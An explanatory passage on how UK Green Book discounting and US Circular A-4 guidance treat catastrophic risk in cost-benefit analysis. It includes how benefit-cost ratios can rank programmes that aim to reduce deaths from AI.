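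British analysts discount lives and health by 1.5% a year. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* attributes 1.0 percentage point of this to catastrophic risk, which covers disruption from outside the project and a small premium for economy-wide risk. Over 60 years, this allowance alone removes 45% of a benefit's value. If a programme prevents catastrophes, the allowance reduces the value of its benefits because of the kind of event it is meant to stop. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) may lead to a different allowance.

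The main US guidance for analysing regulations, a federal manual called Circular A-4, is older than most of this debate. In January 2025, the White House order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) revoked the manual's 2023 version and reinstated the one from 2003. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) had called the 2003 version "vague" on catastrophes whose probability analysts can't quantify, and doubted that it was state of the art even when it was new.

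The Green Book allows analysts to use benefit-cost ratios to choose between options that serve the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. A department whose objective is to reduce deaths from AI can therefore use the ratios to rank all three programmes in the example. If it sets a separate objective for each severity band, its analysts can't use the ratios to compare the three programmes.
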